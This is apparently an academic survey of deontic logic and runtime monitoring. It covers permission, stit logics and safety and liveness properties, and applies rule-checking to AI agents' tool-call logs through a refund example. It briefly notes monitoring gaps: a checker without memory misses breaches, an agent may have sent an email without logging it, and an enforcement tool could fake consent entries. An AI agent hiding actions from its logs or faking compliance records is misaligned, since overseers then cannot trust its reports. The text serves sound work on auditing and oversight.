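If a host expressly offers a guest two options and one is forbidden, the guest still has permission for the other. If neither is forbidden, the guest has express permission for each. Suppose the host expressly offers five dishes, and a doctor has forbidden three. The first principle rules out those three, and the second then gives the guest a separate permission for each of the remaining two.

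### One acceptable act is enough

Bentzen takes the opposite view of permission. His models contain a set of acceptable individual acts available to one agent in one situation, and each act can belong to several kinds. A kind is permitted if at least one acceptable act belongs to it, and obligatory if all of them do. The agent may eat a pear because there is an acceptable way to do so.

Free choice usually fails on such a definition. Bentzen saves it by changing the meaning of "or". In his logic, "run or hide" covers all the acceptable acts of running and hiding, provided there is at least one of each. Otherwise it covers no acts. A permission to run or hide therefore guarantees at least one acceptable act of running and one of hiding. So free choice does not require every act of a permitted kind to be acceptable, and the main argument for the strict definition fails.

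The altered "or" creates a problem of its own. Suppose an agent must send a letter, and no acceptable act is an act of burning it. Then "send or burn" is empty, so every acceptable act falls outside it. The logic therefore makes it obligatory not to send or burn the letter, which in English sounds like a ban on sending it.

A logic can also have both notions of permission. Castro and Maibaum (2014), in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, treat an action as a set of events. They call it strongly permitted in a state if all its events are permitted there, and weakly permitted if at least one is. This differs from von Wright's usage, in which strong permission is express permission. In the traffic example, driving is weakly but not strongly permitted, which is a better description than "neither permitted nor forbidden".

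Their logic was designed for reasoning about faults in computer programs, where one may want to forbid a program from reading and writing the same memory location at once. With a finite vocabulary, each event corresponds to one complete combination of basic actions, so two drives that involve the same actions are the same event. "Every" therefore ranges over the finest kinds that the vocabulary can distinguish, not over individual acts in von Wright's sense. This lets a computer test whether a formula is valid using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, whereas most comparable logics need exponential time.

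### Acts that comply exactly

The philosopher Kit Fine's work on commands suggests another answer to the pear objection. His truthmaker semantics explains a sentence's meaning by what exactly makes it true, rather than by all the complete situations in which it is true. For commands, the counterparts of truthmakers are acts that comply exactly, with no irrelevant parts. Shutting the window complies exactly with "Shut the window", but shutting it while humming does not, because the humming is irrelevant. An act that complies with "Shut the window and lock the door" has a shutting and a locking as parts.

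Suppose now that a kind is permitted if every act that exactly complies with it is acceptable. Free choice still holds, because any act that complies with "work" or with "relax" also complies with "work or relax". Eating a pear while killing somebody is no longer a counterexample, because the killing is not part of what makes the act one of eating a pear.

Requiring exact compliance excludes side acts, but not acts done in bad circumstances. Eating a stolen pear complies exactly with "Eat a pear", and so does eating the last one, which the host had promised to somebody else. Likewise, the visitor who smokes beside the oxygen cylinder does nothing besides smoke. To exclude these acts, a rule must mention the circumstances. *Compliance and Command III* extends Fine's account to commands of the form "if S then do X", where S may concern how things are or what else the agent has done.

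### Choices at a moment

Most of these logics represent little or nothing about who acts and when. The logics of "seeing to it that", or stit logics, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988, start from agents and the times at which they act. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, van Berkel (2023) describes their picture of time as indeterministic, meaning that the future can unfold in various ways and agents narrow these down by choosing.

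A history is one complete course of events, and many histories can pass through the same moment. At each moment, an agent's options divide these histories into groups. The agent chooses a group, and chance and other agents settle which history in that group comes about. "Ann sees to it that p" is true at a moment on a given history if p holds on every history in the group she chooses there.

Suppose Ann and Ben are in a waiting room, and at nine o'clock each can either light a cigarette or not. If Ann chooses not to, she sees to it that she doesn't smoke, but she doesn't see to it that the room stays free of smoke, because the histories consistent with her choice include one on which Ben lights up.

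John Horty added obligation to this framework by ranking histories by their value and using the ranking to identify the best choices. Ann ought to see to it that p if all the best choices guarantee p. This account explicitly includes the agent and the moment, but not kinds of act. As Bentzen notes, Horty wrote that there are individual openings of windows but nothing to group them together. Stit logic can describe a choice by its result, such as the window being open, but not as an act of opening.

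The difference between individual acts and kinds of act matters when agents lack knowledge. Suppose two cards lie face down, and a player wins by picking the queen. One of her options wins, so in a causal sense she is able to win. But for all she knows, she may be at a moment where the queen is on the left or at one where it is on the right. She knows how to win only if there is something she could do at both moments that would win at each. A choice belongs to a single moment, so we have to group choices from different moments, for example as "picking the left card". Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, added types of action for this purpose. Picking the left card wins at only one of the two moments, and so does picking the right card, so in this sense the player is unable to win.

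Other logicians think that adding action types is unnecessary. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, address three puzzles about knowledge and obligation that Horty and Pacuit had used to argue for types. *Doing without action types* (2021) shows that a standard stit logic with knowledge can simulate the analyses of ability that use types. These results concern what agents know and can do. They don't remove kinds from rules, since a "No smoking" sign still has to apply to different people's choices at different moments because of something those choices share.

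### Norms, actions and facts

Goranko proposes a language with separate expressions for norms, actions and propositions. "Smoking in the building is forbidden" is a norm, which can be in force but is neither true nor false. "Chuck Norris is smoking" is a proposition about the performance of an action. The language can also express the propositions that a norm is in force, that an agent complies with it, and that an agent's performance of an action is legal. The ban and the fact that Chuck Norris is in the building together imply that he is forbidden to smoke. If he smokes anyway, he violates the ban.

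In the models, each state of the world has a list of the basic actions that are obligatory, permitted or forbidden for each agent. All agents then choose simultaneously, and each can choose several actions, since rules such as "do not drink while driving" concern combinations. An agent complies with a ban on smoking if smoking isn't among its chosen actions. Norms apply to all agents by default, so Goranko mostly leaves out "every" and "some". One exception he mentions is the requirement that at least one author of each accepted paper register for the conference.

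One of Goranko's rules of inference bears on permitted kinds of act that have forbidden instances. If an agent is permitted to do α and does α, then the agent's doing α is legal. Under this rule, the smoking by the visitor beside the oxygen cylinder is legal, while his lighting of a flame violates a ban. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because legality belongs to an agent's performance of a named action, not to a single act that falls under both names. This resembles Goldman's view that the smoking and the lighting are two acts. He leaves open how norms extend from basic actions to compound ones, so Goranko's framework doesn't yet settle free choice.

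### The fish in the river

When several agents act, the same permission can be ambiguous in another way. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi 2024) describes a large factory that opens on a river where a smaller one upstream can already dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day. More than 100 grams a day in total will kill the fish. If the large factory dumps 20 grams, the fish survive whatever the other factory does, so this action ensures their survival. If it dumps 60 grams, the fish survive only if the other factory dumps no more than 40, so this action merely admits of their survival.

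The city permits the factory to dump any amount as long as the fish aren't killed. This could mean that the city permits every amount that guarantees the fish survive, which is up to 40 grams, or every amount at which they might survive, which is up to 100 grams.

Other permissions mean only that some permitted action has the result. Suppose a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams. Then 20 grams would be safe but not permitted, so not every safe amount is permitted. A permitted amount such as 35 grams would still ensure survival. If the minimum were 50 grams, no permitted amount would ensure survival, although some would leave it possible.

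Permission takes four forms, depending on whether the rule concerns every action or some action, and whether it concerns ensuring or admitting. Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the others. With a single agent and no chance events, ensuring and admitting coincide, so only the difference between "every" and "some" remains. An algorithm can find all the states of a finite system in which a formula is true, in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system.

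### Who, what and when

The systems fill the roles of act, agent and occasion differently:

| System | Act | Agent | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerberg | set of possible realizations | none | none |
| Bentzen | individual act with its kinds | one, unnamed | one situation |
| Castro and Maibaum | set of events | none | state |
| Fine | act that complies with a command | person commanded | condition in the command |
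| Stit | choice among groups of histories | named | moment |
| Horty and Pacuit | choice, grouped into types | named | moment |
| Goranko | named action, basic or compound | named, or everyone | state |
| Shi | action available in a state | named | state |

Segerberg's logic can't express that smoking is forbidden to Ann but not to Ben, or forbidden today but not tomorrow, unless we include the person and the day in the action's name. Goranko's and Shi's models can express both. But like von Wright's [p](a,o), they identify an act by its agent, action and state, so a customer's two simultaneous withdrawals still count as one unless the bank gives them different names.

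## Which rules can be checked against a record of what was done?

A bank that wants to know whether its customers kept to one withdrawal a day has to look at its records. Acceptable alternatives explain what a rule means, but an auditor can't inspect them. She has only a record, a finite list in order of time of what agents did. To check a rule against it, she chooses among three verdicts:

- "Violated" means that the rule stays broken however the record continues.
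- "Satisfied" means that the rule holds however the record continues.
- "Not yet settled" means that some continuations would keep the rule and others would break it.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses the same verdicts for monitoring software. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, of which an observer has seen only the beginning, and treats "not yet settled" as the lack of an answer rather than a third truth value. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that later events cannot change the other two verdicts, because any continuation of a longer record also continues the shorter record it extends.

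By this standard, a no-smoking rule isn't satisfied even after ten years without a cigarette, since somebody may light one tomorrow. Even if auditors find no violations of a standing ban, the verdict is still "not yet settled".

### Bans, duties and permissions

One entry in the record is enough to show that somebody has broken a ban, and no later good behaviour undoes the violation. A ban that expires can also be satisfied. If nobody smokes during Friday's concert, the smoking ban for that concert is satisfied when the concert ends.

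By contrast, a duty with a deadline, such as paying a club fee by 1 March, is satisfied as soon as the member pays and violated if the date passes without a payment. The passing of a date adds no entry to the record, so if the last entry is from 20 February, the auditor also has to know today's date. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) therefore defines the verdict for a record together with a current time, which may be later than the last entry.

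If a duty has no deadline, no finite record can show that it was violated. Someone who must eventually repay a loan can still repay it tomorrow. If the duty also recurs, as when an office must eventually answer every request, no finite record can show that it was satisfied either. Whatever the office has done so far, it might answer all pending and future requests, or it might receive a new one and never answer it.

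When the man with the loan dies, the record of his conduct is complete, and if he hasn't paid, he has broken his duty. Amjad and colleagues mention logics for completed finite sequences, but set them aside because the systems they have in mind keep running. Such a logic may suit people, and programs that have shut down, as long as the auditor knows that no further acts can follow.

The holder of a permission can't violate it, whether or not he uses it. But if the permission comes with a ban on interfering, an auditor can check whether other people obeyed that ban. She also needs to know which permissions are exceptions to bans. If a car park is closed to everyone but doctors, she has to know whether the driver of a parked car is a doctor before she reports it.

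| Rule | Can a record show a violation? | Can a record show that it is satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoke here | yes | no |
| Pay by 1 March | yes | yes |
| Pay at some time | no | yes |
| Answer every request within 30 days | yes | no |
| Answer every request at some time | no | no |
| You may smoke here | no | yes, from the start |

### Two porters on three rounds

Ann and Ben are now porters in a hospital, with rounds at nine, ten and eleven in the evening that each last a quarter of an hour. Nobody may smoke on a round, and a porter must sign the ward register on every round, given the opportunity:

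∀a∀oF[smoke](a,o)

∀a∀o(C(a,o) → O[sign](a,o))

C(a,o) means that a is on shift on round o and has the register within reach. An auditor arrives at half past eleven and finds four entries:

| Time | Agent | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Ann | signs the register |
| 9:05 | Ben | signs the register |
| 10:03 | Ann | signs the register |
| 10:06 | Ben | smokes a cigarette |

An act-by-act check tests each entry separately to see whether a rule forbids that act. The three signings pass and the smoking fails, so this check finds one breach.

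The auditor can instead go through the six pairs of a porter and a round. For each pair, she checks that porter's entries during that round for an act of smoking and an act of signing. If there is no signing, she asks whether the porter could have signed. The four entries don't show this, so she also needs the staff roster, which shows that Ann worked all evening and Ben went home at half past ten. The register was on the desk throughout.

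| Porter and round | Entries | Ban | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, nine | signs | kept | kept |
| Ben, nine | signs | kept | kept |
| Ann, ten | signs | kept | kept |
| Ben, ten | smokes | broken | broken |
| Ann, eleven | none | kept | broken |
| Ben, eleven | none | kept | does not apply |

This check finds three breaches. Neither Ann nor Ben has an entry at eleven, and only the roster distinguishes her omission from his absence. If the auditor had come at five past eleven, Ann's duty for that round would not yet have been settled.

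Reporting every act that isn't a signing would not repair the act-by-act check. It would report Ben's cigarette at ten, which is the right act to report for von Wright, who identified a stretch of an omission with what the agent did meanwhile. But if Ann signed at 9:02 and pushed a trolley at 9:04, it would report her too. To treat the two differently, the check has to look for a signature elsewhere in the record, and then it no longer takes each act alone. The repair doesn't help at all at eleven, because the record contains no act by Ann to report.

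The check over pairs treats a missing entry as a missing act, so if somebody tears a page out of the register, Ann may be accused of omissions she never committed. With the ban, a lost entry could instead hide a violation, such as Ben's cigarette. For the check over pairs, the auditor also needs a list of porters from another source, because a third porter who was on shift and did nothing all evening would not be in the record.

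Besides omissions, an act-by-act check misses breaches that depend on earlier acts. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. Reading and sending are each harmless on their own, so a checker needs a memory with two states, "no file read" and "file read", and must reject any send in the second state. The limit of one withdrawal a day also requires memory. A checker that screens an AI agent's tool calls one at a time, without remembering earlier ones, would miss breaches of either rule.

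### Safety and liveness

Two properties from computer science explain the pattern in the table of rules. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, take a property to be a set of infinite executions, namely those in which a requirement holds. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that already rules P out:

σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β (σᵢβ ∉ P)

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is that beginning followed by β. Informally, a safety property excludes some "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and that nothing later can put right. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ in P, so the required "good thing" always remains possible.

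Every violation of a safety property eventually shows up in a finite record, whereas no violation of a liveness property ever does. Some duties are safety properties, so this distinction isn't the same as the one between bans and duties. A duty to pay by 1 March is a safety property because the passing of the date without a payment is a bad thing in the required sense. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource. "Nobody waits for ever" isn't a safety property, but it becomes one if "for ever" is replaced by a maximum waiting time. A rule-maker who wants to be able to prove breaches of a duty should therefore give it a deadline.

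Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Suppose a patient must fast until her operation, and the operation must take place. A record that she ate breakfast before the operation shows a violation, but no finite record can show that the operation will never happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in P̄ but not in P. P is then the intersection of P̄ and L. L must be a liveness property, because if some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in P̄ but outside P. Removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

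A rulebook can't be judged rule by rule. The same paper proves that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. For example, one rule might be "either nobody ever smokes, or from some time on the lamp stays lit for ever", and another "either nobody ever smokes, or from some time on the lamp stays dark for ever". No record can show a violation of either rule alone, because the lamp may still come to stay lit, or dark, for ever. But it can't do both, so together the rules ban smoking, and a single cigarette violates that ban.

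### When is it worth watching?

Amjad and colleagues call a record good for a property if every continuation has the property, and bad if none has it. They adopt the existing term "ugly" for a record that no further entries can make good or bad, so further monitoring is pointless. They use these terms to order several definitions of "monitorable" by strength, and they verified their proofs by computer.

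A rule is weakly monitorable if at least one possible record yields a verdict. Suppose a member must either pay a lump sum on joining or keep making payments from time to time forever. If she pays the lump sum, she satisfies the rule. If she doesn't, her record is called "ugly", because no number of later payments can settle whether she will keep paying. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that whether a property is worth monitoring can depend heavily on the record so far, as it does here.

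Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's stricter definition requires that no record be ugly. All safety properties meet it. So do all guarantee properties, such as paying at some time, which a finite record can always confirm when they hold. Strong monitorability requires that every course of events eventually lead to a verdict. Only properties that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as paying by 1 March, meet this requirement.

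An auditor who doesn't know which sort of rule she is checking can't tell from "not yet settled" whether a verdict may still come or whether the answer will stay the same however the record continues. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) points out this problem and, in response, refines the undecided verdict for rules with time limits. It also defines a stricter form of monitorability that requires a verdict within a set number of events.

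Even when a verdict exists, a monitor can't always give it at the earliest possible moment. To declare a rule satisfied before anything has happened, a monitor would have to establish that the rule holds on every possible course of events, and for several logics of real time no algorithm can decide this. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) therefore studies monitors whose verdicts are correct but may come later than necessary.

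### Quantifying over people in a log

The properties so far are sets of executions, with no variables for agents. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, add them. Their logic has "every" and "some" over individuals, together with time limits on words such as "eventually" and "since". One of their examples requires that whenever a program stores a value x in one place, it store x in another place within five time units:

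□∀x(in(x) → ◇[0,6) out(x))

The box means "always", and the diamond means "at some time", here less than six units away. The monitor accepts rules that consist of "always" followed by a formula that refers only a limited distance into the future, so they are all safety properties. It discards data it no longer needs. If every table in the record is finite and only a limited number of entries can have the same timestamp, the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the data in the record.

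*Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) applies the logic to the European Union's data protection regulation. One of its simplified formulas requires that for every person d, if d asks an organisation for access to the data it holds on d, the organisation grants access within 30 days. The variable d ranges over people, as Makinson recommended, and the formula has no variable for individual requests. If Ann asks on 1 June and again on 10 June, a single reply granting access on 20 June satisfies the formula for both requests. If the law requires two replies, the log has to number each request.

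The logic can also be used to count withdrawals, because it numbers the positions in a log separately from their times, and several positions may have the same time. If the bank makes a separate entry for each withdrawal, Ann's simultaneous withdrawals by card and by telephone occupy two positions. The withdrawal in the later position then violates a rule against a withdrawal that follows another by the same customer on the same day. The position serves as a name for the individual act. This avoids the problem with Hintikka's variable for acts, because checking the log never involves considering whether an entry might have been an act of another kind.

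Arfelt and colleagues formalised parts of eight of the regulation's 99 articles and found actual violations in a log from industry. Some of the other articles don't concern the conduct of an individual organisation, and some concern its set-up, such as the duty to appoint a data protection officer. Others depend on what a message says. A log can show that an organisation sent Ann a notice, but a person has to read the notice to judge whether it informs her properly. Similarly, for the rule that nobody may use personal data without consent or another legal ground, the check shows whether somebody claimed a legal ground before the data was used, but not whether a court would accept the claim.

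### Stopping a breach before it happens

A monitor that checks each step just before it happens can sometimes prevent a breach instead of reporting it. Schneider studied mechanisms that stop a program when its next step would violate a policy. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, because it can't use what the program would have done later and must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps.

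Not all safety properties can be enforced in this way. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) compares two rules. One forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failed attempt, and the other requires a delivery within three time units of every request. The mechanism can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because that rule is broken when the clock ticks a fourth time after a request without a delivery, and no mechanism can prevent the tick.

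A more powerful tool can perform the missing act itself. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that delete a user's data just before the 30-day deadline for a deletion request. The policy must specify which events such a tool may cause, suppress or only observe. Otherwise, if the rule is that nobody may process data without consent, the tool could achieve perfect compliance by writing a consent into the log whenever somebody processes data.

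### Deaths and purposes

An entry may not show at first which kinds an act falls under, as with von Wright's driver, whose victim died later. A ban on killing is still a safety property, because the death is an identifiable point after which the violation can't be undone, but that point may come days after the act. A check that examines each act only when it happens will miss the driver's violation, so the auditor has to keep the case open and connect the later entry with the earlier one. A lawgiver can limit the wait by ruling that a death counts only if it comes within, say, a year of the injury.

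Waiting doesn't help if the kind of act depends on an intention. When a nurse opens a patient's file, the log entry is the same whether she is preparing his treatment or is curious about him because he is her neighbour. In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt consider how to audit whether an organisation uses data only for the purposes that people agreed to, and propose to identify each purpose with a business process. An auditor at the hospital could then check the record to see whether opening the file was a step in treating this patient. But this tests where the act fits in a procedure, not what the nurse intended, so a nurse who opens her neighbour's file out of curiosity will pass if she also happens to be treating him.

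### Totals and comparisons

Suppose the city forbids Shi's two factories from discharging more than a combined total of 100 grams a day, and one discharges 60 grams and the other 45. No single discharge exceeds the limit, and neither factory's own record shows a breach. Once an auditor merges the two records chronologically, the rule is an ordinary safety property, and the breach occurs when the running total passes 100 grams.

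Merging records isn't enough if a rule compares what happened with what would have happened. Suppose a program decides on housing applications and must ignore the applicant's religion. A refusal is acceptable if and only if the program would have refused the same application with a different religion on it. The record of one execution contains only one decision, so it can't show whether the program would have. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats such rules as properties of whole systems. An ordinary property is a set of executions, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, and so classifies systems by everything they might do.

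The housing rule is a hyperproperty, and two executions are enough to show a breach of it. An auditor runs the program on two applications that differ only in religion, and if the decisions differ, she has found a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safe if any breach of it can be shown with at most k finite executions. For example, a system that splits a secret into k shares may be required not to reveal all of them. Each execution might reveal only one share, but k executions together could reveal the secret. Clarkson and Schneider proved that one can check any k-safe rule as an ordinary safety property of a single system made up of k copies of the original running side by side. A human clerk can't decide the same case afresh a second time, so an auditor checking his decisions has to compare similar applicants instead.

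Other hyperproperties resemble liveness. If a service must respond in under a second on average over all its executions, no finite sample shows a violation, since enough quick responses elsewhere could bring the average down. Requiring every response to take under a second would make the rule a safety property, but also stricter. Some secrecy rules require that certain executions be possible, and an auditor who hasn't seen one can't conclude that it never occurs. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* lists this among the requirements that nobody can enforce by observing individual executions.

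### Checking a procedure in advance

To find out whether a procedure complies before anybody follows it, a company has to check every record the procedure could produce. A procedure with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions can run in 1,048,576 ways.

*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2020) distinguishes two questions about such a procedure. Partial compliance requires at least one way of carrying it out to comply, and most versions of this problem are NP-complete. Full compliance requires every way of carrying it out to comply, and checking this is coNP-complete in general. It is easy to confirm that a given execution breaks the rules, but finding such an execution may take a very long search. The paper shows that checking full compliance takes polynomial time if the procedure is well structured and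 has no loops, and if each rule is a conditional obligation built from simple facts or their negations. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) established that with a more expressive language for obligations, full compliance is coNP-complete even for a single unconditional obligation, so the number of rules is not the main source of difficulty.

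## What are the act, the agent and the occasion when an AI uses tools?

A company can check a fixed procedure before anybody follows it. An AI agent chooses its steps while it works, so an auditor has to rely more on the record of what it did. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes such an agent as a program that works in a loop. The program gives a language model the user's request and other context. The model's output selects a tool, such as a payment service, and the program calls it. The program may then pass the result back to the model, and the loop continues until the task ends.

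Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains an identifier, the tool's name, such as "get weather", and its arguments, such as "New York". The reply repeats the identifier and contains the result, with a flag if something went wrong. None of these fields gives the time of the call or the person the agent is acting for, so whoever keeps the record has to add both.

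OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard entries for monitoring AI software, also includes the agent, its version, the model and the conversation, but not the user. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, since adopted by an IETF working group, requires logs to record the user, if there is one, along with the agent, the tool, the action requested, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that the draft's September 2026 version still doesn't require the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent made a refund, but not the amount.

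### Ann returns a lamp

Suppose Ann bought a lamp for €80 and a shade for €60 in one order, number 71, and a chair for €150 in another, number 72. She complains to the shop's customer-service agent, which can hand account changes to a sub-agent, another AI agent that does part of the work. She reports a broken lamp at 14:03 and a broken shade at 14:04. The shop's record of tool calls looks like this:

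| Time | Caller | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | service agent | check identity | Ann's account | passed |
| 14:03 | service agent | refund | order 71, €80 | paid |
| 14:04 | service agent | refund | order 71, €60 | paid |
| 14:06 | sub-agent | change address | Ann's account | done |
| 14:08 | service agent | ask supervisor | refund of €150 for order 72 | refused |
| 14:09 | service agent | send voucher | Ann's account, €10 | sent |
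| 14:10 | service agent | close case | Ann's case | closed |

The shop has five rules:

- The agent may not refund more than €100 without a supervisor's approval.
- It may make at most one refund per order.
- It must check the customer's identity before any change to an account.
- It must tell the customer when the shop refuses a request.
- It may offer a voucher.

To apply them, an auditor has to decide what in the record counts as an act, an agent and an occasion.

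### Is a tool call an act?

The obvious candidate for an individual act is a single tool call, though one call can do many things. The tool's name can indicate the kind of act, and the arguments narrow it down. The MCP documentation includes a tool that runs any database query it receives, and a single query might delete one customer's data or everybody's. Similarly, one line of shell commands can copy a file, email it and delete the original. The name of such a general tool shows almost nothing about the kind of act. To tell whether an agent broke a rule against deleting customer data, an auditor must read the arguments and perhaps check what changed in the database.

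Several calls can also make up one act. In a contest log that BitGN (2026) published, an agent has separate commands for approving and closing a refund. Google Cloud's *Return and refund* describes a ready-made service in which a customer can return several items from one order. A shop that refunds each item separately would record several payments for what the customer regards as one refund, as happened with Ann's lamp and shade.

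The identifier of a call also does not settle how many acts there were. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if a tool needs a confirmation before it can finish, the agent's program repeats the call with the answer attached and a new identifier. An auditor who counted identifiers would count one such refund twice. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a new request's identifier to differ only from those of requests still awaiting a reply, so a program could use the same identifier for a refund in the morning and another in the afternoon.

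Failed calls complicate this further. MCP uses the same error flag when an outside service breaks down and when a shop's own rules block a request. The agent made no refund in either case, but the shop refused one only in the second. The auditor can't tell from the flag alone whether the customer was owed an explanation, so she has to read the message that came with it.

### Who made the refund?

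Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent with the running program and give it exactly one identifier. They treat the language model as something the program uses, and forbid giving the model the agent's credentials. If the shop replaced the model, the agent could keep its identifier. This suits a rule about refunds that the shop wants to enforce whichever model it uses. But to enforce a rule that a newly released model may not handle refunds, the shop also needs the model's name in the record.

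One program may also hold hundreds of conversations at once. "The agent has checked the customer's identity" would then be true during Ann's chat even if the agent had checked only Ben's identity in another chat. The shop can avoid this by treating each conversation as a separate agent, or by keeping one agent and having the rule specify which customer must be checked.

The record should also distinguish the agent from the person it acts for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that logs often show an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. It proposes a credential that names both. Without one, an auditor can't check a rule that allows staff but not AI agents to make refunds. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail server lists four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or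 a person may have used the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke a rule. MCP has a field for the calling program's name, but the program fills it in itself and the protocol doesn't verify it.

With sub-agents, it may be unclear whose conduct the rule concerns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks who is accountable if agent A asks agent B to delete a file and B deletes it. Its sample log entry names both agents and links B's task to A's. In Ann's case, such a link would show that the sub-agent changed the address because the service agent asked it to, but not which of them the shop's rule was meant for. The rule-maker has to supply von Wright's relation R, which specifies to whom a norm applies.

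Some rules concern two agents together. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines one agent that is permitted to read confidential documents about a deal and another that is permitted to write to a trading desk. Both stay within their permissions, but a breach still occurs if information from the documents reaches the traders. To find the breach, the auditor needs a record of where the content of the second agent's message came from. A formula that begins with "for every agent" and then considers each agent's acts separately would not capture this breach.

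### Turn, task or case?

An occasion could be a turn, meaning one message from Ann and whatever the agent does in response. It could be a task, such as refunding the lamp, or Ann's whole case, which might last several days.

MCP could group calls into sessions until 2026, but Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that sessions had been removed because servers are easier to run if each request can stand alone. The documentation now warns that an open connection isn't a conversation, since a program may send unrelated requests through it. To connect one call with another, a server issues a label, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an argument. The calls therefore show which case they belong to only if somebody has given the case a label. OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can link the calls while Ann stays in one chat, but if she comes back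 the next day, she may start a new conversation about the same case, with a different identifier.

On von Wright's account, an occasion also requires an opportunity and the agent's ability to act. The auditor learned this about the porters from the roster. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the list of tools available to it at the time. MCP allows a server to show different tools to callers with different permissions, and OpenTelemetry has an entry for the list. If the service agent had no tool for checking identities that afternoon, not checking Ann's was not an omission, although the rule still forbade changing her address.

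### Deontic logic for AI agents

Several recent works use deontic logic to write rules for AI agents or to formalise institutions' policies. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) express each rule as an operator with an actor, an action and a condition. For example, the ban on deleting user records has the variable "any actor", the action "delete" and the condition that the target is a user record. This is close to the extension von Wright suggested in 1951, which has a variable for persons and a name for a kind of act.

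Their system reduces every tool call to a subject, an action and a resource. If both of Ann's refunds have order 71 as their resource, they get the same description, "service agent, refund, order 71". Enforcing a limit of one refund per order would require further information to distinguish them. The system does handle time for duties. For example, an agent that installs software must notify the head of security by a deadline.

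*PolicyKG* (2026) translates the policies of institutions into logic. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes

∀x(Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))

The quantifier ranges over people and stands outside the operator, as Makinson would have wanted. But the formula has no variable for occasions, so it leaves open whether a student must register again next term. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) likewise attaches the agent to the operator, as in "agent i ought to do A, given B". *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) writes laws for robots using whole sentences as the smallest units, so it has no variables for acts, agents or occasions. In Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), an agent at a given decision point ought to take the available action with the best expected outcome. This resembles Horty's ranking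 of choices.

None of these works appears to discuss what the variables in such rules should range over. Applying the dispute between Hintikka and Makinson to tool calls is therefore an extrapolation from their examples, and none of these authors defends it.

### The five rules, written twice

In the formulas below, x and y stand for acts, a and b for agents, o and o′ for occasions, and n for an order. C(a,o) means that agent a is handling a case in which the shop refuses a request on occasion o.

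| Rule | Over acts | Over agents and occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above €100 | F∃x(refund over €100(x) ∧ ¬approved(x)) | ∀a∀oF([refund over €100](a,o) ∧ ¬approved(a,o)) |
| One refund per order | ∀nF∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ refund(x,n) ∧ refund(y,n)) | ∀nF∃a∃b∃o∃o′(o ≠ o′ ∧ [refund n](a,o) ∧ [refund n](b,o′)) |
| Check before change | O∀x(change(x) → ∃y(y is an earlier check for x)) | ∀a∀oO([change](a,o) → ∃o′(o′ is earlier in the case ∧ [check](a,o′))) |
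| Tell of refusals | ∀x(refusal(x) → O∃y(y tells the customer of x)) | ∀a∀o(C(a,o) → O∃o′(o′ is later in the case ∧ [tell](a,o′))) |
| Vouchers | P∃x voucher(x) | ∀a∀oP[offer voucher](a,o) |

The record of Ann's case gives these verdicts:

| Rule | Over acts | Over agents and occasions | What the record would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above €100 | kept if the payments are two refunds, broken if they are one | kept if occasions are turns, broken if they are cases | a number for each refund, and any approvals |
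| One refund per order | broken if the payments are two refunds, kept if they are one | broken if occasions are turns, kept if they are cases | a number for each refund, and all other refunds for the order |
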